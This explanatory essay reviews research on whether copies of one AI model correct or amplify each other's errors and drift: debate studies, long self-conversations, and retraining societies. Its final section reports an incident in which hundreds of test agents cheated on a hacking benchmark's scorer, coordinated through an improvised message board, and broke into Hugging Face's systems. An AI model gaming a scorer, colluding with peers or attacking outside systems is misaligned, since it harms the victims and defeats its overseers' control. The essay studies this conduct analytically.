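Suppose the editor has checked its sample of entries and tells the cataloguer that there was never a forger. If the cataloguer agrees, it may have recognised that the objection was sound, or it may have given way just because the editor was firm. To tell these cases apart, researchers have copies of a model discuss questions with known answers, then count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

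### What a debate score hides

The usual set-up is called *multi-agent debate*. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) uses a typical version with three copies of one model.

1. Each copy answers a multiple-choice question on its own.
2. Each copy reads the answers and reasoning of the others. Its instructions allow it to change its answer if it finds a genuine error in its own reasoning, and otherwise tell it to defend its position.
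3. The copies do this for three rounds.
4. The group's answer is the one that most copies give at the end. If there is a tie, the option that comes first in the alphabet wins.

Researchers often report only how many of the final answers are right, which combines two opposite changes. In a *correction*, a wrong majority becomes right. In a *collapse*, a right majority becomes wrong. The model GLM-4.6 produced these results on 200 questions, with its reasoning mode switched off:

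| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell from 76% to 75.5%, so anyone who saw only those two figures might think that the debate had done nothing. In fact it changed eleven outcomes. If p is the share of first majorities that are right, c the share of those that collapse, and k the share of wrong majorities that debate corrects, then

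change in accuracy = (1 − p)k − pc

GLM-4.6 corrected about 10% of its wrong majorities and lost only about 4% of its right ones. It still ended up slightly less accurate because it started with three times as many right majorities as wrong ones. A model that starts out 90% right has to correct wrong majorities at nine times the rate it loses right ones to maintain its accuracy. Debate therefore becomes riskier as models improve, unless they also lose right majorities less often.

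### How often copies lose right answers

Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses in their main set of 6,925 debates, which used questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many academic subjects. About nine in ten of these debates used one of three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B), which got only about half of the questions right before any discussion.

An operator worried about collapse could keep the first majority in every debate and ignore any later change. In the 6,525 debates among open models, this would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This policy would be worthwhile only if a collapse were more than 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction. That could be true for a safeguard, since an AI that abandons a sound value may do more harm than one that keeps a minor mistake.

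The 804 corrections probably overstate how often copies persuaded a mistaken majority, because the first "majority" was sometimes a tie. If three copies choose C, F and H and the right answer is F, the alphabetical rule makes C the group's answer, so the group is counted as wrong. If just one other copy then switches to F, that counts as a correction.

Models differed widely in how many right majorities they lost:

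| Family | Models | Right majorities lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2% |
| Qwen | Six models | 25.1%, or about 4% after reruns |
| Meta | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% |
| Phi | Phi-4-mini | 10.2% |

The first Qwen figure is misleading because four of the six models were reasoning at length, and most of their responses were apparently cut off by a length limit before reaching an answer. In a rerun with reasoning switched off, those four models lost between 2.4% and 6.5% of their correct majorities.

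Some of the other figures rest on very few cases. Sonnet 4.5 lost two of its 93 correct majorities. Haiku 4.5, a smaller related model that was not part of the main comparison, lost 11% of its correct majorities, even though it started out right on 82% of its questions. The rates are also not strictly comparable, because each model had a different pool of questions, chosen partly by how readily that model changed its answers.

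How often a model changes its mind is weak evidence of whether it does so for good reasons. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost correct majorities about four times as often. In 200 debates, GPT-5.4-mini went from a right answer to a wrong one once and from a wrong answer to a right one ten times, which raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 76%.

Of the 253 collapses, 149 began in the first round of discussion. Collapses were also much more likely when the copies had disagreed at the outset, but early disagreement precedes corrections too, which makes it less useful to operators as a warning. Li and colleagues tried a rule that restored the first majority whenever the first round overturned it. On a separate set of debates with many collapses, the rule prevented 74 collapses but also prevented 56 corrections. All of its benefit came from the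 four Qwen models with the cut-off answers. In the reruns, it prevented 16 collapses and 17 corrections.

### Whether peers add anything to a second look

A copy might improve its answer during a debate only because it gets to think again. To test this, Li and colleagues saved a set of first answers and continued from them in two ways. In peer debate, each copy saw what the others had written. In private revision, each copy got the same instructions and number of rounds but saw only its own previous response.

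Across 12 combinations of model and test, private revision ended with accuracy 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than peer debate. Much of peer debate's apparent advantage came from ties, which the researchers counted as wrong. Groups of copies working alone tied more often because nothing led the copies to converge. When the researchers gave partial credit for ties that included the right answer, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of peer debate to 0.4 points against it.

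Peers therefore seem to have helped a little, mostly by getting the copies to settle on one answer. In all 12 cases, copies working alone were less likely than copies with peers to turn a right majority into a wrong one. This counts somewhat against the argument that a mind left alone amplifies its deviations, although three rounds on an exam question may be too few for amplification to appear.

The researchers ran a similar comparison with models that reason at length before answering. In all eleven tests, some right majorities collapsed and some wrong ones were corrected. Private revision always ended with fewer right answers than peer debate, though in four of the tests the difference could have been chance. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b lost 2.2% of its right majorities instead of 3.1%, but it also corrected 12% of its wrong ones instead of 16%. These were open models with at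 most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier systems.

Voting is another way to get one answer from several copies, without discussion. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared a standard debate among three copies with a vote among five separate answers from the same model. Averaged over seven text-only tests, debate beat voting by 1.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-14B, but was 0.2 points worse for InternLM3-8B. Debate also used far more text than simpler methods, since each copy has to read what the others wrote.

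In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li argue that, on average, debate adds nothing to voting. *M3MAD-Bench* cites their work to explain why extra rounds of debate hardly helped: without a reliable signal of the truth, discussion may just change opinions without making them more accurate.

If copies switch answers at random, the changes could cancel out on average. Suppose two of three copies are right, and in each round every copy adopts one of the three current answers at random. Each copy then has a two-thirds chance of being right, so the expected number of right copies stays at two. If they continue until they all agree, they will agree on the right answer two times in three, whereas a majority vote at the start would have been right. In the earlier jury example, with three peers who are each right 70% of the time, random copying would remove the whole gain from voting, lowering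 the group's accuracy from 78% to 70%.

Debate can beat voting only if the copies favour right answers over wrong ones when they revise. The open models in the 6,525 debates apparently did, since random copying would not produce an 8.5-point gain over the first majority. But some of that gain may have come from the extra rounds of thinking.

*M3MAD-Bench* also tested an adversarial debate in which one copy of a model had to challenge the other, and this did not help. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38% in this format, compared with 51% when it answered alone, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 66% to 60%. An agent told to object to everything will also object to correct answers, and the other agent then has to work out which objections to ignore.

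### Arguments, confidence and numbers

A copy might give way because an argument is good, because a peer sounds sure, or because it is outnumbered. Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of being outnumbered. After a model answered a question, they challenged it with a message in favour of another answer, worded at one of four strengths from tentative to emphatic. Half of the challenges included a note that other experts agreed.

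In 20 of 22 models, stronger challenges made more difference than the note did. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer 30 percentage points more often under strong challenges than under weak ones, while the note added 2 points.

This may not show that models respond mainly to reasons, because in the version for models run locally, even the strong challenges contained hardly any reasoning. The strongest asserted that the answer was "definitely" the other one and that the model had made a fundamental error, which the challenger could explain "if needed". Much of the apparent effect of arguments may therefore come from a confident tone. If the editor announced firmly that the entries were in code, the cataloguer might believe it without seeing any evidence.

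In an earlier round of tests, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned a right answer 76% of the time when challenged, while GPT-5.4 did so only 6% of the time. This suggests that stronger models can be much harder to talk out of a right answer, though nobody can check the figures because the researchers did not keep the individual records.

Li and colleagues also told each model either to judge only the logic and disregard group agreement, or to pay attention to consensus because groups are often right. All 22 models changed their answers more often when told to respect consensus. Mistral Small 4 did so 65% of the time, compared with 7% when told to disregard agreement, but the instruction made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B (70% and 68%). Operators can apparently make some models less likely to change their answers. Because most of these challenges argued for wrong answers, however, the results do not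 show whether a model instructed this way would still accept a good correction.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate often made answers worse. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in groups of three and for two rounds, and compared the vote before the discussion with the vote after it. These are the results for groups of three copies of one model:

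| Model | Common-sense questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

The changes for GPT-4o-mini are too small to mean much, but the weaker models mostly lost accuracy. Across all the groups, including mixed ones, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

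The instructions may partly explain why Wynn and colleagues' results are worse than those of Li and colleagues. Wynn and colleagues asked each agent to treat the others' reasoning as additional advice and give an updated answer, whereas Li and colleagues asked each agent to change its answer only if it found a genuine error. The two studies also used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

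Like the people in Asch's experiments, an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also promised the agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise it, because paying people reduces partisan bias in their answers to factual questions. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more.

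### Knowing when to refuse

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu removes the arguments. A model answers a question, sees how many peers chose a different answer, and then answers again. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after seeing that three peers had all chosen it.

Hu points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. A safeguard that blocks harmful revisions and lets beneficial ones through would therefore have to determine whether the first answer was right, and a model that could do this reliably would hardly need correction from peers.

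Researchers can measure how well a model knows whether its answers are right. They take a signal such as the model's stated confidence and calculate the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. No filter reliably separated harmful revisions from beneficial ones. One filter caught about 95% of the harmful revisions but also blocked most of the beneficial ones.

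Hu also changed the models' activations along a direction associated with being correct, hoping to make them rely more on right answers. Within the range where the models remained usable, this changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. A model seems to have something like a general tendency to give way, which operators can increase or decrease without making it better at telling good corrections from bad ones.

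The reasons a model gives for changing its mind also do little to show whether the change was right. Hu trained a simple text classifier to predict which of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5-7B had abandoned a right answer, using the model's written justifications. The classifier scored 0.46, no better than guessing. A more capable reader might find something it missed. Still, if the cataloguer writes a thoughtful paragraph about why the editor convinced it, an operator should not take that as proof that the editor was right.

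Peers can still be useful, because Hu's limit applies to signals that the model already has. A peer that brings new evidence can improve the model's judgement before the model decides whether to revise. In Hu's main experiment, the peers provided only a count of their votes. The editor's shipping records could help much more, as long as the cataloguer examines them and doesn't just notice that the editor disagrees.

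Models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers were unanimously wrong as when the peers disagreed among themselves. An operator could therefore reduce harmful revisions by showing the cataloguer the full range of peer opinion instead of a summary of the consensus.

### When most of the group starts out wrong

A confused cataloguer with a sensible editor is a favourable case. If most of the peers share an error, as they would if they had drifted together, the pressure to agree pushes the one that is right towards the error.

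Estornell and Liu (2024) analysed this situation theoretically. According to Wynn and colleagues, they describe a "tyranny of the majority" in which agents tend to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it is right, and the group becomes an echo chamber.

Hu found something similar in groups of 6 to 24 agents, mostly small models from one family. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups agreed on the right answer in 71% to 100% of cases when most agents started out right, and in 0% to 32% when most started out wrong. The tipping point was below one half, and a simple model put it at 36% to 39% of agents being right, so a large minority with the right answer could sometimes win. Neither adding agents nor hiding how confident the peers were made a difference.

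Debate among copies seems able to settle a close disagreement, but it rarely overturns an error that most copies made at the start. With GLM-4.6, for example, debate left the majority wrong in 43 of the 48 cases where it started out wrong.

*M3MAD-Bench* examines 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and sorts them by cause. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, which the paper calls "collective delusion". In 17, the right answer came up but did not become the final answer. In the remaining 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong group or the discussion itself deteriorated.

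The 65% figure is the share of failed debates that end in collective delusion. If 10% of debates fail, that is 6.5% of all debates, and if half fail, it is about a third. A sample of failures also leaves out every debate in which the agents started with a wrong assumption and talked each other out of it. Without those debates, nobody can calculate how often a shared mistake survives discussion.

The 65% figure also doesn't show that discussion caused the failures. Of GLM-4.6's 49 wrong final answers, 43 were already wrong before the discussion began. A vote without any discussion would have got those 43 questions wrong too, though someone reading the debates might well mistake the three copies' agreement for mutual reinforcement. The 65% is better evidence that agents fail to challenge shared errors than that they create them through discussion.

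### Questions without an answer key

All the questions in these experiments have a right answer that the researchers know. The forger theory also has a right answer, since either there was a forger or there wasn't, even if the museum never finds out. But there is no answer key for judging whether a change in the cataloguer's self-image or values is a collapse or a correction, such as when it starts to see itself as an investigator or gradually comes to value an exciting discovery over an accurate catalogue.

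Researchers could use the cataloguer's attitudes on Monday as a reference point and count movements towards and away from them. But they would be crediting peers for restoring the default even when the change was an improvement, as with the copy that rightly doubts it is ChatGPT.

The experiments also differ from the museum in how disagreement arises. Copies in a debate start with the same question and no history, so they disagree mainly because of chance variation in how a model generates text. The debates therefore test how copies handle errors they share better than they test whether a peer with a separate history can correct individual drift.

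When a question has no right answer, an agent can't check a peer's calculation for errors, so the number of peers on each side may matter more. Hu cites two relevant studies. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) found that individually aligned agents, meaning those that act on the values people intended, can settle into a stable, misaligned consensus once the group passes a tipping point. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied conventions, where any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one, and found that a large enough committed minority could change the whole group's convention. A few stubborn copies might therefore hold a group to its original values or lead it away from them.

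## Where copies of one model end up when they talk at length

The copies in those debates had a question to answer and stopped after a few rounds. Friends and colleagues steady each other over much longer periods, often with no question to settle, so long, open-ended conversations between copies are closer to what social anchoring proposes. In several experiments with such conversations, the copies drifted together far from where they started.

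### Two copies of Claude

In 2025, Anthropic ran conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, telling them little more than that they had complete freedom. The results appear in the model's system card, a report on its testing. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages containing only blank space.

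Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations settle into from many different starting points. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do any of this.

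The same state appeared in automated safety tests where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one of them, Claude began by planning a covert network with darknet nodes and dead drops, then drifted far from that harmful role and ended up writing short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse.

Anthropic also explained the set-up to Claude Opus 4, gave it transcripts of the conversations and asked for its interpretation. Because this copy had not taken part, it resembled the fresh reviewer that the argument for anchoring relies on. It expressed surprise at the content but approved of it, and concluded that such conversations should continue. Anthropic had not asked it to look for faults, so other instructions might have produced a more critical reading. Still, if all copies find the same end state attractive, they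 seem unlikely to report movement toward it as drift.

### How a slight leaning could build up

The usual explanation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview about their work at Anthropic, discuss his account, which has roughly these steps:

1. Training leaves the model slightly inclined to be warm, curious and appreciative.
2. One copy writes a message that is a little warmer than the conversation calls for.
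3. The other copy takes up that tone and adds its own inclination to it.
4. The first copy reads the result and does the same again.

If each message were 5% warmer than the one before, the warmth would grow more than elevenfold over 50 messages. Each message would differ only slightly from the last, so neither copy would have an obvious point at which to object. Each copy's partner resembles the agreeable chatbot in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, except that here both sides can change.

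Bowman thinks the account is about right. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that a loop that kept exaggerating warmth should become more and more manic, but these conversations eventually calm down until the copies send each other almost nothing. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation doesn't explain this, since the copies move from philosophy to elation to silence rather than becoming steadily more extreme in one direction. He was also surprised that this one tendency so reliably dominated the others a model must have.

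Anthropic also found that when the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual phase. Bowman similarly describes the copies finishing with a subject, becoming grateful for having discussed it, and only then becoming blissful. So the later stages may come partly from having to go on talking after the conversation is over. If so, the remedy in this case would be easy, since an operator could let the copies stop.

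Neither explanation has much direct evidence. Testing the first would require measuring whether each message is warmer than the one it answers.

### A different ending for each model

If conversations between copies always ended in the same place, the cause might lie in the situation and not in the model. Ko and Geiping examined this with debates on 20 controversial social and policy topics. Two copies of one model took opposite sides, each with a few arguments to start from, and exchanged messages for 20 turns. (Claude Opus 4.5 had only 10 turns, because of the cost.)

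The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, using a program that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They subtracted the average for each topic so that two conversations would not count as similar just because they were about the same policy. They used the final message of each debate as its endpoint. Debates from all the models started in roughly the same region and gradually moved into a separate region for each model.

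To measure how separate these regions are, Ko and Geiping calculated a *basin separation score*:

score = (average squared distance from the model's endpoints to those of its nearest neighbour) / (average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers treat a score above 1 as a sign that a region is separate, but the formula can't give a score below 1. Its numerator always equals the model's own spread, plus the neighbour's spread, plus the squared distance between the two centres. If endpoints were points on a line, and two models both finished at 0 in one debate and at 2 in another, their regions would be identical, yet each model would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. Their regions may still be distinct, because clusters can be widely scattered in most of the 384 dimensions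 and clearly apart in a few, but the score doesn't establish that.

The other checks are more convincing. Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with a neutral "discussant" role, and the conversations still separated by model. They repeated some of the debates three times with different random seeds, and the runs ended in similar regions. They also found a similar pattern when they converted the text into numbers a different way. Where a model's conversations with itself typically end up seems to depend largely on the model.

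When all copies of a model drift to the same place, they cannot correct that drift by pulling on one another. Models also vary greatly in how much their copies try to pull each other back. Another model rated every message in these debates for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Nemotron averaged 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal, although one copy in each pair had instructions to oppose the other. Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative, with 0.12 for agreement but still only 0.19 for rebuttal.

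The results for opinions are more reassuring. After each turn, the copies rated their own position on the topic from 1 to 5. In the conversations with neutral roles, these ratings levelled off at a value typical of the model, on the supportive side for Grok and below the midpoint for Claude Haiku. The copies came to talk in a similar way, but their opinions did not become steadily more extreme, at least within 20 turns.

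### Sixty messages of free conversation

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let pairs of copies talk for 60 messages on any topic, starting from "Hello!". They ran seven models five times each. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the conversations into six phases, from ordinary exchange to compressed symbolic language, and counted the last two phases as spiritual bliss.

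Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there, so the state is not limited to Anthropic's models. But Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in the earlier phases. The two speakers in a conversation followed similar paths, so neither provided a fixed point of comparison for the other.

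A conversation can also drift without becoming spiritual. In one example, two copies of Grok followed what appears to be an invented lawsuit about a flood. Message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket" and added another hearing, order or appeal. The classifier put this conversation in the first phase, plain and task-oriented exchange, because the scale measures progress towards one particular attractor. The cataloguer and the editor would probably score as normal too if they spent a month working out the founder's code together.

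The researchers then had the models answer two questionnaires after each conversation. One measures agreement with 18 statements about the world, such as "Most things in the world are good." Without a prior conversation, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than a sample of 5,171 people did. After the conversations, their ratings rose on all four scales and came closer to the human ones.

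Whether this counts as drift depends on the reference point, since the models moved away from their own default and towards ordinary human opinion. Lopez-Sola and colleagues could compare answers from before and after assistant training in only one model family. Llama 3.1 70B answered within or just below the human range before that training, and well below it on three of the four scales afterwards. Long conversation might therefore weaken an effect of assistant training, but this is a guess because the researchers ran no dialogues with Llama.

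The other questionnaire covers 42 philosophical questions. After a conversation, the models were less inclined to explain things by mechanisms and more inclined to hold that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that all behaviour is determined. They also moved towards the view that moral standards "cannot be judged by an external standard". The opening instruction alone produced some change, but the full conversation changed more answers and by larger amounts. Each model's results come from one conversation, so they may partly reflect what that pair of copies happened to talk about.

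Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted differently. It answered all 42 questions when shown no conversation, but declined all of them when shown its own. It said the exchange had shown how little it could know about its own nature, and that it would not go back to "performing certainty". A museum might welcome this caution in a cataloguer, but it might also be unable to get a straight answer about a date.

### Drift and harm are separate measurements

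Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested whether models that had come to doubt external moral standards would behave worse. They gave the models 300 harmful requests on scientific subjects such as biology and chemistry, again with the finished conversation in context. The share of safe responses rose in every model that had room to improve. The rise was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, smaller for Grok and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. The Claude models were already almost always safe.

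Safe responses rose most after conversations that ended in spiritual bliss, but this may reflect which models had those conversations. They came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the others came mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok. Suppose any long conversation adds 30 points to Gemini's safety and 5 to Grok's. If only Gemini reaches bliss, safety will rise 30 points after blissful conversations and 5 after the rest, even if bliss has no effect. The researchers make the same point. They also ran DeepSeek conversations that began with an arithmetic problem and never became spiritual, and these too made harmful requests less likely to succeed.

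The score also counts some responses other than refusals as safe. GPT-4o-mini judged each response under instructions to accept a refusal, an answer without informative content, or an answer that showed no grasp of the dangerous term in the request. The researchers did not count incoherent answers as safe, but a coherent answer too vague to be useful would pass. A model that had just spent 30 messages on stillness and infinity could easily produce such answers.

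Another test in the same research shows that the score can be misleading. When a model's instructions said it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, its share of safe responses rose sharply. The model had mostly become more likely to refuse, since it also refused many more harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect after the conversations, using 250 harmless questions. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of them than before, so their gains did not come just from a general reluctance to answer. Grok refused about six times as many as before. The researchers did not run this test on Qwen, which had one of the largest gains. The test counts only refusals and partial refusals, so it gives little evidence of whether the other answers were useful.

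These questions also cover only one kind of harm, helping with dangerous science. They don't test whether a model in this state would agree with a user's delusions, as Qwen did in one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations. So the safety result is encouraging but narrow. Still, an operator who measured only the movement in beliefs would have predicted the wrong change in these responses, and measuring only the responses would have missed the movement.

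### Networks of copies

Researchers have also simulated populations of copies that exchange opinions, and Ko and Geiping summarise the main results. In 2024, Chuang and colleagues found that simulated agents were strongly biased towards a consensus that fits established science, which the researchers traced to shared training data and training on human ratings. The same year, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that agents in simulated debates tended to conform to the model's own social biases, regardless of their assigned perspective.

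Later studies are broadly consistent with this. Cau and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model debate over several rounds, and the copies moved towards agreement. Some agents persuaded others more than they were persuaded, partly through logical fallacies. Shimao and colleagues (2026) describe networks of this kind that behave chaotically, so not every population settles into a stable state.

Since chains of learners return to their prior, one would expect conversation to pull copies of a model towards the model's own leaning. When the leaning is towards established science, the pull corrects errors. But it also acts on assigned personas, which were supposed to make the editor different from the cataloguer. An editor that is sceptical only because of its instructions may gradually lose its scepticism in conversation and be left with the opinions that both agents got from training. Telling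 the agents to argue may not prevent this. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which instructions to debate made the agents' personas less stable.

### A closed society that retrains itself

The weights stayed fixed in all these conversations, so a restart would have undone the drift. Wang and colleagues tested their argument about isolated societies on systems that keep what they learn. All their agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds.

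One system had two agents. A questioner wrote problems, a solver trained on them, and the questioner then trained on the solver's results. In the other, the agents discussed a topic and saved summaries of what they had gathered to memory. After each round, the researchers tried to extract harmful answers with 50 requests and an automated attack designed to break safeguards. They also gave the agents TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions.

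In the pair that retrained, the answers' average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and the agents chose the true answer less often. The system with memory gave way to the attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries passed on and reinforced factual mistakes, much as the cataloguer's notes did.

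The decline is evidence against assuming that a closed group will keep its values, but weaker evidence about how the company of other agents affects drift. The starting score of 3.6 was already high, because the attack worked well on the original model, and it rose by half a point. The questioner was asked to set problems, not to watch for changes in the solver's values. Wang and colleagues describe no control group, and repeated training can weaken a model's safeguards even when it trains alone. Fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to", according to the title of the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues that supplied the harmfulness scale. A single agent that retrained 20 times on ordinary problems might have declined just as much.

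### The comparison the argument needs

If social anchoring works, a drifting copy with company should end up closer to its reference point than it would alone. None of the four experiments with conversations or retraining made this comparison.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Copies that could end the conversation and copies that could not | The effect of having to continue |
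| Ko and Geiping | Opposing roles, neutral roles and pairs of different models | The effects of the role and of the partner's model |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | Conversations, the opening instruction alone and no instruction | The effect of talking, beyond that of the instruction |
| Wang and colleagues | Earlier and later rounds | Change over time |

Lopez-Sola and colleagues came closest to testing a copy working alone. In an extra test on DeepSeek, they replaced the conversation with 59 turns of Wikipedia text, which checks whether a long text is enough to change a model's answers. This removes the partner, but it also removes the model's own words, so it doesn't show how a copy's answers change when it works alone.

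These conversations lack a comparison with a copy writing alone, so their drift has at least two possible explanations. The partner may cause it by repeating each of the model's leanings back in a stronger form. Or any model that keeps writing without a task may eventually produce strange text, with or without a partner. Some evidence points to the second explanation. A single model that kept paraphrasing its own text also settled into a fixed pattern, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues (2025) in which models' stated beliefs shifted after extended reading as well as after discussion.

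The experiments also began with both copies in their normal state, whereas the museum's problem begins on Friday, when one copy has drifted and the other has not. Li and colleagues' comparison of peer debate with private revision did include copies that worked alone, but it used exam questions, lasted three rounds and included no copy that had already drifted.

A suitable experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take a conversation in which a model has already adopted a theory like the one about the forger, and continue it with three different partners: a fresh copy, a copy that has drifted just as far, and a script that only replies "please continue". They would then ask the model in each version the same questions about the catalogue that it answered on Monday, and repeat them after 5, 20 and 60 messages. They would also have to question the fresh copy. If the cataloguer moved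 halfway back towards its Monday answers while the editor moved halfway towards the forger theory, researchers who questioned only the cataloguer would wrongly think the pairing had worked.

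## What groups of agents did when some of them went wrong

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all of them ran on one model, and they exchanged messages throughout. The agents could see each other breaking the rules and had many chances to object, though nobody had planned this as a study of peer correction.

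*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from advanced AI. They had six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to AI agents, so many of their counts are estimates.

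### How the group formed

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep the agents apart. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them worked out how to leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for ideas.

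Three hours later, 53 agents were posting on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents mainly hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the automated scorer for their exercises worked, so that they could fool it. On 11 July, one agent found a way in and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board that had taken part then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 active at the time. The attack faded when many agents stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the others.

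Most of these agents were already trying to cheat when they found the board. Measured against the instructions they started with, they had deviated in largely the same way before they communicated with each other.

### What a newcomer did with the notes

About ten hours after the first message, a new copy arrived with the same exercise as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. It asked for the older agent's notes. When it read that the older agent had already inspected a certain piece of code, it concluded that it didn't need to check that code itself.

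The newcomer took over the project and became one of its main organisers. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The newcomer's history was nearly blank when it arrived, but it used that advantage to push the project further instead of questioning it.

The agents also spread a mistake through the notes. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the answer to any exercise without solving it. But they inferred from the published description of the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the nonexistent check. The inference was reasonable, but they had all drawn it from the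 same few documents, and nobody on the board could tell them what the real scorer did.

An agent that had seen the answer to its own exercise called itself "poisoned", meaning it expected to fail whatever it did. Such agents believed they had little left to lose, and other agents used that belief to talk them into risky experiments.

The messages the agents left for each other on the board also survived restarts, which clear an agent's conversation. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, describes a later episode from OpenAI's own report, in which agents running on a different model found the old messages on 19 July and built on the earlier work.

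### Why they joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
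| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

In their summary, the investigators give loyalty more weight than these numbers support. They write that the agents joined because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The two accounts may be compatible, since information about the scorer would have helped an agent and everyone else on the board. But the table suggests that most agents would have had a reason to join even if they didn't care about the others. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

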